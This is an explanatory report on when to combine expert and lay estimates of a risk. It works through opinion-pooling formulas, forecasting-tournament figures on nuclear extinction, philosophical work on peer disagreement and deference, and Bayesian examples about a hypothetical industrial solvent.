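# When to split the difference between expert and lay judgments of risk

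## What does it mean to split the difference on a risk?

To split the difference is to settle a disagreement somewhere between the two positions. People often do this with risks. When specialists call a risk small and the public calls it large, an estimate in between can seem sensible. Some defend the practice because it is fair to both sides or because both sides can accept the result. Others defend it as a way to get closer to the truth. These are different claims, since a fair estimate can still be badly wrong. Philosophers and statisticians have studied the claim about truth under the names "peer disagreement" and "opinion pooling", and psychologists have tested parts of it.

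In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked for the probability that incidents involving nuclear weapons would cause human extinction or cut the world's population below 5,000 by the end of 2050. The median answer was 0.12% among 13 nuclear experts and 1%, about eight times as high, among 478 college graduates in a parallel survey. What should someone who knows only these two numbers believe?

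Each answer in such a survey is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence can also take the form of odds, the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation, so 1% becomes 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds is the log odds. On a log odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%. This suits rare events, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred matters a good deal.

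A domain expert has specialist training or research experience in the risk's field. A layperson has neither specialist knowledge of the risk nor a tested forecasting record. The tournament also included 89 superforecasters, generalists who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, though on short-term questions. The median among the 88 who answered this question was 0.01%, a twelfth of the experts' figure.

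### Two averages

Suppose an expert puts a risk at 0.1% and a layperson puts it at 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. In odds, the expert's figure is 1 to 999 and the layperson's is 1 to 9. The geometric mean of those odds, which is the square root of their product, is about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%. Either result could be called the middle. If the event would kill a million people, the arithmetic mean implies about 50,000 expected deaths and the geometric mean about 10,000.

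Both averages allow for unequal weights. Let *p* be the expert's credence, *q* the layperson's, *r* the combined credence, and *w* the weight on the expert, a number from 0 to 1. Linear pooling is the weighted arithmetic average:

r = w·p + (1 − w)·q

Geometric pooling of odds raises each person's odds to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results:

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)]^w × [q/(1 − q)]^(1 − w)

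Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a weighted average of log odds. With more than two people, each gets a weight and the weights sum to 1. For the expert at 0.1% and the layperson at 10%, the formulas give:

| Weight on the expert | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 75% | 2.58% | 0.32% |
| 90% | 1.09% | 0.16% |

Equal weights under the geometric formula give almost the same result as linear pooling with nine tenths of the weight on the expert. So "equal weight" doesn't determine a number unless the formula is also specified. The equal weight view holds that a peer's conclusion should count for as much as your own. Martini and Sprenger (2015) complain in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* that its defenders often leave vague which function combines the opinions.

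The choice of formula matters much less near the middle of the scale than it does for rare events, the usual subject of disputes about catastrophe. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric result is 49%.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean with a simple model in which one of your sources is right, the others add nothing, and you cannot tell which is which. Your credence should then be the plain average of theirs. The essay also objects that averaging log odds can break the rules of probability. If three experts assign probabilities to three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, averaging their log odds can give each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%.

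However, the arithmetic mean barely reflects differences between very small numbers. The average of 10% and one in a thousand is about 5%, and so is the average of 10% and one in a trillion. If the low figure comes from someone who knows the field, averaging this way loses a lot of information. (The essay's reply is that very low figures may come from unreliable people, and that a single extreme answer can shift an average of log odds by any amount.) Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue against linear pooling as a route to well-founded belief, though they accept it as a fair procedure. They point out that geometric pooling gives the same result whether people learn a new fact before or after pooling, while linear pooling generally does not. Their argument assumes that everyone starts with the same information, which experts and laypeople seldom do.

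Evidence from forecasting hasn't settled which average to use either. In an online contest to predict American football games, Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, found that the arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean and various averages of odds, unless one could pick out the best forecasters in advance. Readers who replied to *Average probabilities, not log odds* cited questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where averaging log odds did better. Few football games have thousand-to-one odds, so the contest is weak evidence about rare disasters. For those, the geometric mean seems the better default when both figures are carefully considered judgments, and the arithmetic mean when you suspect that one source is right and the other is noise.

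### Outsiders, experts and governments

An outsider, an expert and a government may need different things from the same pair of numbers. The outsider has no evidence of their own and wants to know what to believe. The expert already has a credence, knows the basis for it, and must decide whether the public's disagreement is a reason to change it. Often the expert already knows about the disagreement and may have allowed for it, as with a toxicologist who has spent years studying a chemical the public fears.

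In practice, experts do not easily shift their views, even towards those of people with a good forecasting record. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially moved the other. The tournament could not settle whether either group should have changed its views.

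The best estimate of a risk doesn't always settle what a government should do about it. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) imagines a town of 1,000 adults whose drinking water contains a natural contaminant. Every resident thinks it may be causing the town's high cancer rate and would actually pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's director of environmental protection consults the ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for an activist group. All ten find that the substance tests negative for causing cancer, even at doses far above those in the water. The director explains this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust officials and remain frightened.

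The director has little reason to split the difference on whether the water is dangerous. They should think it very probably harmless, because nothing in the story suggests that the residents know something about the contaminant that the assessors missed. Portney asks a harder question, which is whether the yearly benefits of removing it are $1,000,000, zero, or something in between. The residents' fear is real and the money is their own, so the director could build the treatment plant without thinking the water any more dangerous. Portney then changes the case so that an industrial polluter put the contaminant there and someone is suing. A reader who counted $1,000,000 in benefits must now decide whether the polluter owes $1,000,000 a year, even though ten assessors would stake their reputations on the contaminant being harmless.

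Dietrich and List distinguish a pooled opinion that tracks the truth from one that fairly represents the people whose opinions are pooled. They also separate a compromise, which members adopt only when they speak or act for the group, from a consensus, which each member takes on as their own belief. Martini and Sprenger illustrate how far accuracy and fairness can diverge. They note that letting one person dictate the group's opinion is normally socially unacceptable, but may be an acceptable way to reach the truth if that person is by far the most competent. Equal votes need a special defence as a method for estimating a cancer risk, though not in an assembly.

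The rest of this report is about the beliefs of outsiders and experts. Policy is relevant here only where it bears on those beliefs, for instance where a wish to avoid panic affects what experts are willing to say in public.

### What a group's number leaves out

Strictly speaking, only individual experts and members of the public have credences, so researchers usually report each group's median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. A median doesn't show how widely the answers vary, and it can be far from the most common answer. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while their median was about 15%.

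The number also depends on who is in the sample, and thirteen people is a small sample for a whole field. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the tournament's experts, across all its subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about human extinction is common in that movement. They also noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

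A second study shows how much estimates can change with the panel. Tetlock (2024) surveyed 110 experts on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and their median was 5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, according to the study's press release, PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*. Yet in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance to a nuclear disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. Any disaster of that size also kills at least 10 million, and the five extra years are unlikely to explain why its estimate was higher. Two panels with the same credentials therefore gave estimates that no careful forecaster would give together.

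The gap between expert and lay estimates also depends on the date in the question. The graduates' median estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050, and 2% by 2100. The nuclear experts' figures were 0.02%, 0.12%, and 0.55%. The gap shrinks from fiftyfold for 2030 to less than fourfold for 2100, mostly because the lay figure hardly changes. Plausibly, many graduates wrote 1% to mean "very unlikely" and would have written it for almost any date.

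A follow-up survey supports that reading. The institute went back to its sample of graduates, gave them a list of probabilities for comparison, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median for human extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5%, close to the experts' 6%, to 1 in 15 million. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion of the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff and guessed that tournament participants were less susceptible to it. The follow-up covered only the public, so it didn't test that guess. The lightning example may have lowered answers just as a percentage scale raises them, and neither figure is strong evidence of what the public really thinks. But which figure is used determines whether the public appears to roughly agree with the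 experts or to be far less worried than they are.

### Four possible verdicts

One response to the nuclear figures is to defer to the experts and believe 0.12%, which means setting *w* to 1 in both formulas. Deferring is right if the public's answer contains no information that the experts lack or have overlooked.

Another option is to choose a figure between the experts' 0.12% and the public's 1%, which requires some reason to think that the public's answer carries information or corrects a bias among the experts. With equal weights, the result is 0.56% by linear pooling and 0.35% by geometric pooling of odds. Adding the superforecasters as a third group with the same weight lowers the geometric result to 0.11%, slightly below the experts' own figure. Someone with no idea how to set the weights could keep the whole range, from 0.12% to 1%, as their opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss this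 approach but concede that one person with an extreme view can widen the range until it is nearly useless.

The right answer can also be higher or lower than both estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the philosopher David Christensen's case of a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of it. The colleague's lower figure should still make the doctor more confident, because it is a second opinion in favour of the same dose. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the arithmetic for a similar case. Two investigators start out 50% confident in a claim, gather independent evidence, and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that counts three to one against the claim, so together their evidence counts nine to one against it, and the combined credence should be 10%. Had they both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the same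 reasoning would give 50%.

The reports are the same in both versions, 25% and 25%, but the right conclusion is five times higher in one than in the other. This partly answers the question about the outsider. Someone who knows only the two numbers can't tell what to believe, or even whether the answer lies above or below them. The outsider also needs some idea of where the numbers came from.

Sometimes it is better not to combine the expert and lay estimates, because the groups were answering different questions. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. If many of the graduates were thinking of the collapse of civilisation, or used 1% to mean "hardly ever", their figure does not estimate the event that the experts were judging. Changing the weights cannot fix that, and the outsider would do better to find out what the graduates meant.

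## Does the philosophy of disagreement tell unequal parties to compromise?

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between equals. In an example from David Christensen, two friends at a restaurant work out in their heads what each diner owes. One becomes confident that a share is $43, the other that it is $45. They have done this for years, each has been right about as often as the other, and neither is tired or drunk tonight. Most people think both friends should now be much less sure, and neither should consider their own answer more likely to be correct.

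They compromise by dividing their confidence between two answers, at least one of which is wrong, not by believing that the share is $44. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes a similar dispute at a racetrack. Two equally good judges watch the finish, and one becomes confident that Horse A won while the other becomes just as confident that Horse B did. On the equal weight view, each should now think it 50% likely that their own judgment is right.

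An expert and a member of the public are not epistemic peers, so neither example covers them directly. But Elga's argument is still relevant to them, because it depends on what each person could reasonably think about the other before the dispute.

### Why you can't simply back yourself

Suppose you regard your friend as an equal, but allow yourself to be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever the two of you disagree about who won a race. After one such race, you think it 70% likely that you were right and your friend was wrong, which gives you a little evidence that you are the better judge. After a hundred, you should expect to have been right in about 70 and your friend in about 30, so you become almost certain that you are the better judge. Yet nobody has told you who won any of the races, and all you have learned is that you disagreed a hundred times. Your friend, following the same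 rule, would draw the opposite conclusion from the same races.

Elga calls this absurd and concludes that 70% was too high from the start. Philosophers call the faulty reasoning bootstrapping, because it uses a method's own results to show that the method is reliable. The conclusion holds even if you did judge the races better, since you can't learn that by comparing verdicts.

An expert may still favour their own view if their reason comes from outside the dispute. A toxicologist has such a reason if later cancer rates have borne out the profession's past assessments. But a toxicologist who counts every public scare as a mistake before the outcome is known is bootstrapping, which means using their own judgment as evidence that their judgment is reliable. A campaigner who counts every official reassurance as a mistake before the outcome is known is also bootstrapping.

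### A rule for unequal parties

Elga's full principle applies to any two people. When someone disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal your prior conditional probability of being right. "Prior" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and the other person's answer. "Conditional" means taking account of what you have learned about the circumstances of the dispute. For example, suppose you think that if you and your friend disagree in very hot weather, your friend is 80% likely to be the one who is mistaken. If you then disagree on a very hot day, you should be 80% confident that your friend is wrong.

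Under the principle, your probability of being right in a disagreement is 50% against a peer, lower against someone you consider a better judge, and higher against someone you consider a worse one. Elga points out that, despite its name, the equal weight view does not in general call for averaging two people's probabilities.

Take a layperson who believes that a food additive causes cancer and a toxicologist who believes that it does not. Before thinking about this additive, the layperson would have said that a toxicologist is 90% likely to be right if the two of them disagree about such a question. The layperson's credence that the additive causes cancer should therefore be 10%, even if they were 80% sure before the toxicologist spoke. If the toxicologist puts the chance at 2%, a simple average would give 41%, four times as high. The principle applies to the toxicologist as well. If they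 would also have said 90%, their credence should rise from 2% to 10%. The layperson moves by 70 percentage points and the toxicologist by 8. (Confidence can be one of the circumstances. If toxicologists who are 98% sure are nearly always right, then 90% was the wrong figure for this dispute.)

A person's chance of being right in a dispute can differ from how often they are right overall. Suppose the toxicologist answers 93% of such questions correctly and the layperson 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they will disagree on 414. The toxicologist will be right on 372 of those and the layperson on 42, so the toxicologist is right in about 90% of their disputes. When they disagree, the layperson should therefore give their own answer only about a 10% chance of being correct, even though they do clearly better than a coin toss overall.

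The circumstances can change the answer a good deal. If the toxicologist works for the company that makes the additive, and the layperson has always thought that company scientists are only 60% likely to be right in such disputes, the layperson's credence should be 40%. But the layperson must base that lower rating on their view of company scientists in general, not on the assumption that this one must be corrupt for calling the additive safe.

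Elga discusses a version of the restaurant case in which you get $28 for a modest dinner and your friend gets $280, which seems absurd to you. You may favour your own answer, because you would have said in advance that when you find a friend's answer insane, the friend is probably wrong. However, if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes, your confidence in your answer should return to 50%. Disputes about risk are often like this second case. The toxicologist and the public may find each other's reactions equally ridiculous, so a strong sense that the other side is being absurd gives neither side much reason to favour its own view.

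So far, each person has had a yes-or-no verdict, but when an expert says 0.12% and a layperson says 1%, neither figure is simply right or wrong. Elga gives a more general version of the principle for such cases. Your credence in the claim should equal your prior credence in it, conditional on how the two of you have assessed it. In practice this means asking how often the harm occurs when experts say 0.12% and laypeople say 1%. The answer need not lie between the two figures. *A Higher-Order Approach to Disagreement* (2017) gives a formal account on which equal weight and splitting the difference give different results in almost all disputes between peers. On this account, there can be "synergy", where both people should end up more confident than either was before, or less confident than either was, as with the doctors who were 97% and 96% sure of a drug dose.

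A serious limitation of the principle is that it covers how to use your rating of an adviser but not how to arrive at one, and Elga says he has no substantive answer to that second question. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls, whether rights are central to ethics, and much else. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these connected questions, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough, the principle even implies that she should become more confident in her own view when Beth disagrees.

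A layperson who thinks toxicologists have been wrong about pesticides, plastics and vaccines could dismiss their reassurance about an additive without being inconsistent, but the result could be disastrous. Elga thinks the principle gives no definite answer when a disagreement is so deep that no common ground remains. The principle can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, but only records of who has been right can show whether a rating of 90% is accurate.

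### Does the evidence itself still count?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that under the equal weight view, once two peers know each other's opinions, the evidence they were arguing about no longer affects what they should believe. Suppose both study the same evidence, and one ends up 80% confident in a claim and the other 20%. The equal weight view requires both to move to 50%. But the evidence may really support 20%, and the second person may have recognised this while the first badly misread it. Kelly finds it implausible that the two should then move equally far.

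In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but both people misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. The equal weight view seems to make 80% a reasonable belief, even though neither person had good grounds for it. A defender could reply that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable belief but not enough. Kelly answers that this has an odd result in the first case. Both people would finish with the same evidence and the same 50%, yet one would be reasonable and the other would not.

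He also compares opinions with litmus paper. A strip that turns red is evidence of acid because it reliably indicates acid, and a forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence of rain for the same kind of reason. If opinions and litmus strips count as evidence in the same way, it is hard to see why only the opinions should matter.

Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people's opinions suggest about how well you have read it, which he calls higher-order evidence. He imagines a mathematician who has a valid proof of a famous conjecture. Colleague after colleague examines the proof independently and declares it unsound. The mathematician should still become less certain, because disagreement from competent people is evidence of a mistake. As more peers weigh in independently, their opinions can far outweigh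 the original evidence. But a friend's opinion that one share of the dinner bill is $450 counts for very little if the whole bill is less than that.

The bootstrapping argument does little to weaken this view, because it works against a fixed policy of favouring yourself, which Kelly also rejects. He adds that you can sometimes learn from disagreements alone that someone is not your equal. In his example, a fellow student seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, then spends the term defending flimsy arguments and answering objections badly. You might reasonably stop regarding them as a peer if the arguments really are flimsy. Kelly admits that it can be very hard for you to tell whether they are, or whether you are too dogmatic to see their merits.

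The equal weight view is one form of conciliationism, the view that peers who disagree should become significantly less confident. Conciliationism has been heavily criticised over the past two decades. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, notes that one critic has written its obituary and another has said that there is no hope for it. Justin's defence starts by dividing the view into four claims: an account of who counts as a peer, a ban on dismissing disagreement by appealing to the disputed reasoning, a demand to give both opinions equal weight, and the claim that evidence about your own reliability should affect what you believe about the world. Justin argues that the last claim is part of a wider debate about higher-order evidence. Philosophers have not settled that debate, but if such evidence should change your beliefs, conciliation probably follows.

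The ban on appealing to disputed reasoning has drawn much criticism. In a case that Justin adapts from Kelly, Rory has just read an article about the Black Death, and a normally sensible colleague tells her that it never happened. Surely Rory may dismiss this, because she has excellent evidence that it did. Justin replies that the ban covers only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. If the two are peers on common historical knowledge, Rory must set that knowledge aside, but she may still use the article. Justin concedes in a note that this reply is incomplete. If the colleague has read the same article and is as good a reader as Rory, the ban seems to cover the article too, which would again leave Rory without grounds to dismiss the claim.

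Justin is more convincing about a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The co-pilot points out that they may be short of oxygen at this altitude, and that oxygen-deprived pilots feel clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time. The pilot can't dismiss this warning by citing confidence in the calculation. Similarly, a toxicologist who learns that a standard test often misses slow-acting poisons can't dismiss that warning by citing the additive's good result on the test.

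Kelly could accept that, since he agrees that higher-order evidence, such as a warning about oxygen, counts. The remaining dispute is whether a person who read the evidence correctly may rely on having done so. Kelly's answer seems more plausible as an account of who is being reasonable, but it is hard to follow as advice, because people who misread evidence usually believe they read it correctly.

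### What an outsider can use

An outsider who can't follow the toxicology has only other people's opinions to go on. Kelly accepts that in this situation those opinions settle what you should believe, and Barnett notes in *Belief Dependence* that virtually everyone in the debate should let them count. The dispute over the equal weight view therefore hardly affects the outsider, and neither side tells them to give a toxicologist and a worried neighbour the same weight. Suppose the neighbour says an additive causes cancer and the toxicologist says it doesn't. If the outsider thinks the toxicologist is 90% likely to be right when the two disagree, and knows nothing else about the additive, their credence that it causes cancer should be 10%.

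The two views differ more about the expert. In an established field, they usually agree that the expert should change their judgment only a little. The equal weight view allows this because training and past results are reasons to trust the expert that don't depend on the present dispute, and Kelly's view lets the expert rely on the studies as well. The views can disagree about a specialist in a new field who has no record of tested predictions and whose only reason for claiming to be the better judge is that their theory is correct. Under the equal weight view, the specialist can't use that reason once the theory is in dispute, so they may have to give outsiders a lot of weight. Kelly's view lets them keep their judgment if the evidence really does support the theory.

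### Should an expert's belief replace your own?

If the toxicologist is much better at judging the risk, perhaps the layperson should simply believe what the toxicologist believes. Linda Zagzebski defends a view of this kind, which Lackey (2017) sets out and argues against in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief gives you a preemptive reason, one that replaces your other reasons instead of being weighed with them. You still remember your own reasons, but they no longer count towards what you believe. On her view, you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that believing them is more likely to get you to the truth than working it out yourself.

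Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, then whenever you overrule it you fall back to your own higher error rate, even if you usually give its verdict extra weight. In the additive example, the layperson and the toxicologist disagreed on 414 questions out of 1,000. If the layperson overruled the toxicologist on a random tenth of those, they would get about 33 more questions wrong than by always deferring. She also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green only about three quarters of the time, so they are right about 63% of the time.

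Lackey replies that this shows at most that you should always side with the authority. You could do that while still counting your own reasons, by giving the authority's word enough weight that it always prevails. You could do better by following the authority except when you know that it is wrong, but for that you need your other evidence. Siding with an expert also doesn't require sharing their certainty. A layperson at 10% already sides with the toxicologist in the dispute about the additive, and Raz's argument gives them no reason to go down to 2%.

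Lackey also objects that someone who grew up among white supremacists might conscientiously judge the group's leaders to be the best guide to the truth, and Zagzebski's view would then make it rational to believe them. She adds that the view gives little help when two authorities contradict each other, since choosing the better-supported one requires weighing evidence, and that if you later lose faith in your authority, you may find that you never collected any evidence of your own. Zagzebski allows that an outrageous claim can show that someone is no authority, as when a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey asks how the advice could strike you as outrageous if everything else you know about pills no longer counts.

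On Lackey's own view, experts are advisers whose word is always evidence to weigh with the rest. One objection is that a complete novice has nothing to weigh it against. She answers that the novice may still have evidence about the expert's reliability, and that an expert's word can be strong enough to settle the matter almost by itself. This seems right, though it makes her view hard to tell apart from Zagzebski's in everyday cases. Lackey also suggests that when experts disagree and you can't tell who is more reliable, you can still judge who explains things clearly or listens well. Those are good qualities in an adviser, but they are weak evidence that the adviser's probability is accurate, because a clear and patient toxicologist can be wrong about an additive.

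Elga separates deferring to a person's judgment from deferring to their information. If a weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, you should normally believe 60%. But suppose the forecaster says 5% and doesn't know that you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You can trust the forecaster's judgment completely and still not believe 5%, because you should believe what the forecaster would believe if told about the seeding. A resident who has watched a factory dump waste into a stream at night is in the same position with a toxicologist who tested the water upstream. The resident should work out, or preferably ask, what the toxicologist would conclude after hearing about the waste, rather than average their two estimates.

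Elga thinks that complete deference to anyone's judgment is rare. If a forecaster is confident that it will snow tomorrow, you should expect snow. If the forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that he has gone crazy. So you should defer even to a trusted expert only when their judgment falls within a certain range. Elga adds that you should never be certain of your own ability to pick good advisers. This matters a lot for very small risks. Suppose an expert says that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but you think there is a 1% chance that this person is not a real expert, in which case you would put the risk at 10%. Your credence in the disaster must then be at least 1% of 10%, or one in a thousand. Almost all of that comes from your doubt about the expert, and it is a million times the expert's figure.

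### Do numbers count?

Laypeople so outnumber experts that they might seem bound to outweigh them, even if each layperson's judgment gets only a little weight. Elga accepts something close to this for peers. If 99 people whom you consider your equals have each worked on a question independently and disagree with you, your careful answer should count for only about a hundredth of the total. He finds this a little odd but thinks we should accept it. After all, if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you get a different answer to the same sum, you should believe them.

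Kelly says that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and cites an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted a technical distinction in the philosophy of language, while most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. If students hold a view because their teachers did, the students' agreement adds little evidence to the teachers' own judgment. This applies to experts as much as to anyone else. If a hundred toxicologists all rely on one agency's assessment, their agreement adds little to that assessment.

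In later work, Elga called it "completely uncontroversial" that an extra opinion should change your view only to the extent that you think it is independent of the opinions you have already counted. Jennifer Lackey disputed this in 2013, in an argument that Barnett reconstructs and tries to answer. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he first checks her working, or satisfies himself that she is good at logic, his agreement gives you evidence that her answer alone did not. If he copies blindly, his opinion is worthless. But Lackey says this is because he is being irrational and so isn't Beth's peer, and we need no special principle about dependence to explain it.

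Barnett defends the principle with a case in which everybody is rational. Millions of people determine the sex of chickens by watching how the birds strut, while one person, Dawn, watches how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a passing chicken is female and the millions say that it is male. You should think the two equally likely. The millions all use the same method, so even if they never met or copied one another, they have in effect given you one answer many times over.

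On Barnett's account, one person's opinion depends completely on another's, and so adds nothing to it, if before hearing either you could be certain of the first given the second. This also handles Lackey's examples. If Chad might have found a mistake in Beth's working, you could not be certain that he would agree, so his agreement is further evidence. It adds nothing if you already knew that he had vetted her and would copy whatever she wrote.

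Barnett also calculates how much agreement between two fully independent judges should raise your confidence. If Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, and neither one's success makes the other's more or less likely, their agreement raises it from 83% to 96%. If they sometimes copy each other, the figure falls between the two. It can exceed 96% if they rarely make the same mistake. So if experts and the public tend to go wrong about different things, their agreement on a risk is stronger evidence than agreement between two panels from the same profession. But if thousands of people fear an additive because of one television report, and would have believed whatever it said, their fear is about as strong as evidence as the report alone. Real crowds usually fall somewhere between these extremes, and working out how much evidence they provide requires a formula for correlated errors.

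### When whole groups disagree

A dispute between experts and the public is a dispute between groups, and two groups can be equally reliable even if no member of one matches any member of the other in reliability. In *Group Disagreement*, Skipper and Steglich-Petersen describe three people who are each right 75% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the group is right 84% of the time. That makes it the peer of a group that always follows one member who is right 84% of the time.

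Should two such groups suspend judgment when they disagree? Skipper and Steglich-Petersen say not always. They imagine two groups of 100 people, in which every member is right 55% of the time and each group goes with its majority. In one group all 100 believe a claim, while in the other 49 believe it and 51 do not. The groups are peers and they disagree, but 149 of the 200 people are on the same side. It would be strange for either group to ignore that. The authors' answer is to forget the two group verdicts and combine the individual members, each with a weight proportional to

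log[r/(1 − r)]

where *r* is the chance that the member is right. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight. Someone who is right less than half the time gets negative weight, so that their belief in a claim counts against it. On questions where the public is wrong more often than not, public alarm would be a reason for calm.

An expert who is right 97% of the time gets 8.6 times the weight of a layperson who is right 60% of the time, so the expert outweighs eight laypeople who disagree, but not nine. If 520 people in a poll of 1,000 fear an additive and 480 do not, the rule gives the majority of 40 more weight than four unanimous experts. Hardly anyone would accept that result, and the assumptions are probably at fault. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen's model requires group members to form their beliefs independently, and people who watch the same news do not. It also treats every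 belief as a yes or no, so it ignores the difference between a mild worry and near certainty. And 60% may be far too high for a technical question about which most people know nothing. If the true figure is 50%, the 1,000 answers have no weight.

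## When does the evidence itself put the answer between the two groups?

People usually base their opinions about a risk on evidence, such as test results, past accidents or illnesses in the neighbourhood. Someone who had all the evidence behind both groups' opinions could ignore the opinions themselves. They would start from a prior, their credence before seeing any of the evidence, and revise it using Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for learning from evidence. An outsider who has heard only the two opinions can try to work out what credence that person would reach.

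The theorem is simplest in odds. Every piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, you multiply:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises your credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone.

### One solvent, several answers

In a hypothetical family of industrial solvents, one in ten damages the liver. A factory starts using a new solvent from this family, so the prior probability of harm is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Toxicologists test it on animals and find no damage. A clean result is five times as likely for a harmless solvent as for a harmful one, so its likelihood ratio is 1/5. The toxicologists' odds fall to 1 to 45, a probability of 2.2%. The factory's neighbours know nothing about the test, but they have noticed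 a lot of liver complaints. Such complaints are three times as likely near a harmful solvent as near a harmless one, so the neighbours' odds rise to 1 to 3, or 25%.

Suppose the two bodies of evidence are independent given the truth, meaning that a clean test makes complaints neither more nor less likely among harmful solvents, and the same is true among harmless ones. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so the odds of harm are 1/9 × 1/5 × 3 = 1/15, a probability of 6.25%.

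Counting cases gives the same result. Of 10,000 such solvents, 1,000 are harmful. Say that 18% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones pass the test, and that complaints arise near 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Then 108 harmful and 1,620 harmless solvents have both a clean test and complaints, and 108 out of 1,728 is 6.25%. An outsider who knows the prior and the two opinions, but has seen none of the evidence, can get there too:

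combined odds = (experts' odds × public's odds) ÷ prior odds

The division is necessary because both groups started from the prior, and multiplying their odds counts it twice.

Now suppose that the toxicologists had already taken the neighbours' complaints into account when they arrived at 2.2%. The complaints alone would have led them to 25%, so their laboratory evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 1/15 to lower the estimate to 2.2%. The neighbours' opinion then gives the outsider no new information. The answer is 2.2%, because any move towards the public's figure would count the complaints twice.

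A third possibility is that both groups studied the same test and the same complaints but read them differently, so at least one group has made a mistake. If both are equally prone to error, and their errors in log odds are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the natural estimate is the average of their log odds, which gives 7.9%. A Bayesian who knows that both readings are noisy would also move this estimate a little towards what such evidence usually shows. The restaurant dispute fits this case because both friends have seen the same bill. It is much harder to believe that the toxicologists' neighbours can read an animal study as accurately as the toxicologists do.

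None of these arrangements gives the arithmetic midpoint, 13.6%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the conditions under which each common formula gives exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that may mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. The mean would be right here if the toxicologists' figure were correct for one solvent, the neighbours' figure were correct for another, and the factory's tank were equally likely to hold either.

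The table also includes a second case, in which both groups' figures are above the prior.

| How the evidence is related | Prior 10%, experts 2.2%, public 25% | Prior 1%, experts 5%, public 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have all the public's evidence | 2.2% | 5% |
| Independent given the truth | 6.25% | 37% |
| Same evidence, equal errors | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Alternative cases, equally likely | 13.6% | 7.5% |

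### When the answer falls outside the range

If the two groups' evidence is independent, the answer lies between their estimates exactly when the prior does. For the solvent, the test lowers the probability of harm from the prior of 10% to 2.2%, while the complaints raise it from 10% to 25%, so the two partly cancel. The answer equals the average of the two groups' log odds only if their evidence is equally strong in opposite directions, which would require a prior of 7.9% with these estimates.

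In the table's second case, only one solvent in a hundred is harmful, the toxicologists say 5% and the public says 10%. Splitting the difference would give about 7%. But the toxicologists have evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, and the public has separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Together these multiply the prior odds by about 57, from 1 to 99 up to about 1 to 1.7. Someone with both groups' evidence should therefore put the chance that the solvent is harmful at about 37%, well above either group's estimate.

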